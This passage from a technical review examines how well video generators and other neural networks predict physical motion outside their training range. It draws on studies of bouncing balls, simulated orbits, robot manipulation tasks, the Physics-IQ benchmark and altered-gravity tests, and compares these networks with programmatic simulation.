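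Kang and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks do not solve the problem, but the results in the table are mixed. With a hundred times more data, the large network's error fell by 40% on unfamiliar collisions but rose by 13% on unfamiliar steady motion. More data never brought the error close to its level inside the range.

### A ball slower than any in training

In another experiment, the training balls moved at 2.5 to 4.0 units per second and the test balls at 1.0 to 2.5. Suppose a test ball moves right at 1.5. The frames are a tenth of a second apart, and the ball's centre is at 1.50, 1.65 and 1.80 in the three that the network receives. A simulator with the right law divides the last step, 0.15, by 0.1 seconds to get the speed, and then calculates:

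position = 1.80 + 1.5 × seconds since the third frame

In the last frame, 2.9 seconds later, the ball is at 6.15. The calculation is the same for any speed, familiar or not.

The network drew slow balls too fast, with speeds shifted towards the training range. If it drew this ball at 2.5, the slowest speed in its training videos, the ball would finish at 9.05, almost three units too far to the right. The researchers also added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls moved left as well. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, shows slow balls turning round just after the opening frames after this change.

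Kang and colleagues think that the network falls back on the most similar training video, and their other tests suggest that similarity depends on pixels. It can't depend on which video has the nearest velocity, because 1.5 to the right is closer to 2.5 to the right than to any leftward speed. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the network kept the colour and changed the shape, turning blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. Turning a ball into a square changes only the pixels near the corners, while changing its colour alters all of its pixels. When they used a ring instead of a square, which makes the change of shape much larger, the network did not always keep the colour.

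But the networks did more than replay stored videos. Kang and colleagues removed blocks of speed combinations from the collision videos. If training examples surrounded the missing block, the network predicted those collisions nearly as well as familiar ones, even when the block was large. Each combination produces different speeds after impact, so the network must have blended what it had learned from several examples. Blending works only between known cases, and it fails if the gap between them is too wide. A network trained on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 tended to draw balls of intermediate speed as either slow or fast.

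The errors don't seem to come mainly from misreading the opening frames. In one version of the collision test, the network also received the physical starting state as numbers, and its errors outside the range rose slightly. Image generators have similar trouble with still pictures. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a network trained on pictures of two to seven circles always drew the right number of circles when asked for two to seven, but did so only 52.5% of the time when asked for fewer or more.

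### New combinations of familiar objects

Most new scenes in daily life combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. To test video generators on such scenes, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit one another. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing, and people marked the generated videos that looked physically wrong.

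| Combinations in training | Videos that looked wrong, familiar combinations | Videos that looked wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety, and recommend more varied training videos rather than just more of them. But each combination added 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew with the variety. A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

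This test is more lenient than the one with single balls. Some videos looked right but showed the wrong outcome. Whether a ball fits through a gap may depend on a difference of less than one pixel, so the network could not determine the outcome.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict motion extremely well without learning a law it could use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

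The researchers then tested whether the network could easily learn to give the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is:

force = G × mass of sun × mass of planet / distance²

They trained it further on the size of this force in 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave the correct law every time.

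This comparison is not entirely fair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, so the mass cancels out of the acceleration and has almost no effect on the orbit. The network was given only orbits, so it had little chance of inferring the mass, which the force depends on.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on 1% of the forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, including their directions. Its predictions were poor. Missing masses explain this failure less well, because the planets' masses don't change and the force always points towards the sun, whose position the network received.

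Results from the board game Othello suggest why. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost other details. A network trained on orbits may likewise keep only what it needs to predict the next position, which need not include a force.

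### Robot arms, cloth and water

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026, *ACWM-Phys*) tested a wider range of materials. They trained a separate network for each of eight simulated tasks and tested it on both familiar and changed scenes. Each network receives one frame and the planned movements of a robot or pusher, then generates video of the result. The errors below are squared pixel differences, in thousandths, for the parts of the picture that move.

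| Task | What changed | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | positions or number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stack cubes | direction of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Push a rope | longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Move a cloth | size and starting layout of cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Push sand | layout of the grains | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pour water | amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Move a robot arm | wider reach | 13.5 | 53.8 |
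| Move a two-part arm | goals in new regions | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Xue and colleagues emphasise the robot arm and the cloth, whose errors rose the most, by about 40 and 30 respectively. Proportionally, the rope's error rose more than either, almost fivefold, while the robot arm's rose fourfold and the cloth's, which was already the highest, rose by about half. The error for pushing cubes fell, so the changed scenes must have differed in other ways that affect the score, perhaps in how much of the picture moved.

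Larger networks helped more here than in Kang and colleagues' tests. Quadrupling the number of weights cut the error over the whole picture by 32% for the robot arm in changed scenes and by 19% in familiar ones. Training on four times as many cube-pushing videos halved the error in changed scenes. This may be partly because some of the changes were small. The new rope was only 11% longer than the longest in training, whereas Kang and colleagues' fastest ball was 50% faster than any the network had seen.

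Some errors broke basic rules about objects. When the amount of water was unfamiliar, part of it sometimes disappeared, and a cube disappeared in some of the changed cube scenes. Surprise tests check for disappearances like these.

### Real experiments on film

Commercial generators learn from far more varied videos, but in early 2025 they still had trouble with simple scenes. *PISA Experiments* (2025) tested several on dropped objects and found that most of their videos got even the basic path of the fall wrong.

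The Physics-IQ benchmark uses films of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A video generator receives a description and either the first three seconds of a film or only the last frame of those three seconds, and must generate the next five seconds. The benchmark includes two takes of every experiment, each filmed from three angles. The second take shows how much the outcome varies when nothing is deliberately changed, so it sets the ceiling for the generators' scores.

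Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of this benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear or incorrect descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description didn't indicate the ball's speed, and one generator made the ball stop. The new description says that the ball hits the duck. This resolves the ambiguity about speed but also reveals whether the objects touch, which is what models have to predict in contact-prediction tests.

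Rädsch and colleagues also changed the scoring. Three measures compare where movement occurs in the real and generated videos, where and when it occurs, and where and how strongly. A fourth measures the squared pixel error. The score for a video is the average of four ratios, each capped at 1:

overlap ratio = model's overlap with first take / second take's overlap with first take

pixel ratio = second take's pixel error / model's pixel error

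For example, if the model's overlap is 0.3 and the second take's is 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The original score summed the overlaps across all videos before dividing, so experiments whose two takes matched closely counted for more than those whose takes differed.

The new formula alone did not change the ranking of six generators, but all the corrections together reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. Part of its lead had apparently come from unrelated movement in the films.

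The highest recent scores come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026). The table gives scores out of 100.

| Generator | From one frame | From video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with registry, best of ten | 45.8 | 52.1 |

The registry is an extra set of features inside the generator. These features start as a forecast from a V-JEPA-type network, and training moves them closer to the features of the real future video. In the last row, the generator starts ten videos and finishes only the one whose features have moved furthest from the forecast. The same paper reports 51.2 and 55.1 for another version, but that version had trained on videos of the same experiments filmed from a different angle.

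Even the best generators therefore score well below a repeated experiment. But the scores don't show how well the generators handle unfamiliar motion, because their training videos may have included many similar scenes.

### When the physics itself changes

These tests all kept the laws of motion the same, but Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) changed them in *InfiniteWorld*. Their simulated videos alter friction, bounciness, air resistance or the direction or strength of gravity, or add a force that pushes moving objects sideways. They tested models that answer questions about a video, so the results don't show what a video generator would produce. One task asked which property had changed and gave four options, always including "nothing".

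The table gives results for three of the models. The last column is a new calculation from the published scores.

| Model | Said "nothing" when physics had changed | Correct when physics had changed | Correct when physics was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 21% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 59% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 53% | 14% |

Zhang, Cheng and Peng conclude that models tend to rely on familiar physics over the evidence in the video. This fits Qwen well, which answered "nothing" for 95% of the altered scenes without any frames and still did so for 64% with the video. The two GPT models have the opposite bias, and usually reported a change even when there was none. This bias partly explains their low rates in the first column, much as people's bias towards answering "falls" inflated their accuracy on unstable towers.

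GPT-5.6 Sol's score over all the tasks fell by 12 points when the frames were in the wrong order, so it did use the motion. But it was poor at judging how much a physical property had changed. In another task, it had to say whether a video had the same altered physics as two others. It was right 86% of the time when the physics matched, but only 32% of the time when the same property had changed by a different amount.

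### Where simulation fails

Simulation predicts unfamiliar scenes better than deep networks do when its physics is right. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* tested ProgGen, which predicts with programs, on Kang and colleagues' ball videos. After fitting to only 10 or 100 videos, ProgGen predicted steady motion outside the training range better than any of the networks. With one video, it did about as well as they did.

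But a simulator also depends on assumptions, and it can predict the wrong motion when they don't hold. In the *InfiniteWorld* scenes with upward gravity, for example, a simulator with its usual settings would predict that a rising object falls.

The sideways force is a harder case, because an ordinary engine has no setting for it. The force accelerates an object at right angles to its motion by 2ω times its speed, where ω sets the strength of the effect. With ω at 0.5 per second, an object moving at 1.5 m/s travels in a circle with a radius of 1.5 m. After 2.9 seconds, a simulator without this force would place the object 4.35 m straight ahead, but the object would actually be 0.36 m ahead and almost 3 m to the side. Changing gravity, friction or bounciness would not correct this in general, so someone would have to add the missing force to the engine.

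Wrong assumptions about materials are easier to correct. If a ball leaves the floor at a fraction e of the speed at which it hit, it rises to e² times its previous height. Suppose a simulator sets e to 0.5 when the true value is 0.9. It predicts that a ball dropped from 1 m will bounce to 25 cm, but the ball rises to 81 cm. After one bounce, the simulator could estimate the right value and predict the next bounce correctly. Before that, the motion doesn't show how bouncy the ball is, so any model or person has to guess from its appearance.

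A simulator can also have the right laws and materials but the wrong scene, as when Gemini rebuilt a leaning stack of books without its prop. A simulator that works from images has the same trouble as Kang and colleagues' networks in telling whether a ball fits through a gap when their widths differ by less than a pixel. Running the simulator several times with small changes in position would at least show that the outcome is uncertain.

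### Paths that people predict

None of these results shows whether people extrapolate better than video generators. Kang and colleagues asked people to judge finished videos, not to predict them. Xue and colleagues report no human predictions, and the human reviewers of *InfiniteWorld* checked only whether its questions were usable. The Physics-IQ ceiling of 100 is based on a repeated experiment, so a person might also score well below it.

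The closest human data come from simulation research. Battaglia and colleagues asked people which way towers would fall, and Wang and colleagues had people mark where an object would first touch a zone. Both studies recorded one direction or point per scene rather than a full path, and neither tested video generators on those scenes.

Collecting people's predictions of whole paths would require care, because the way people answer affects how well they do, as in the pendulum problem that Davis and Marcus discuss. Asking people to mark where a ball will be at several moments would probably allow a fairer comparison with a generator than asking them to draw a curve.
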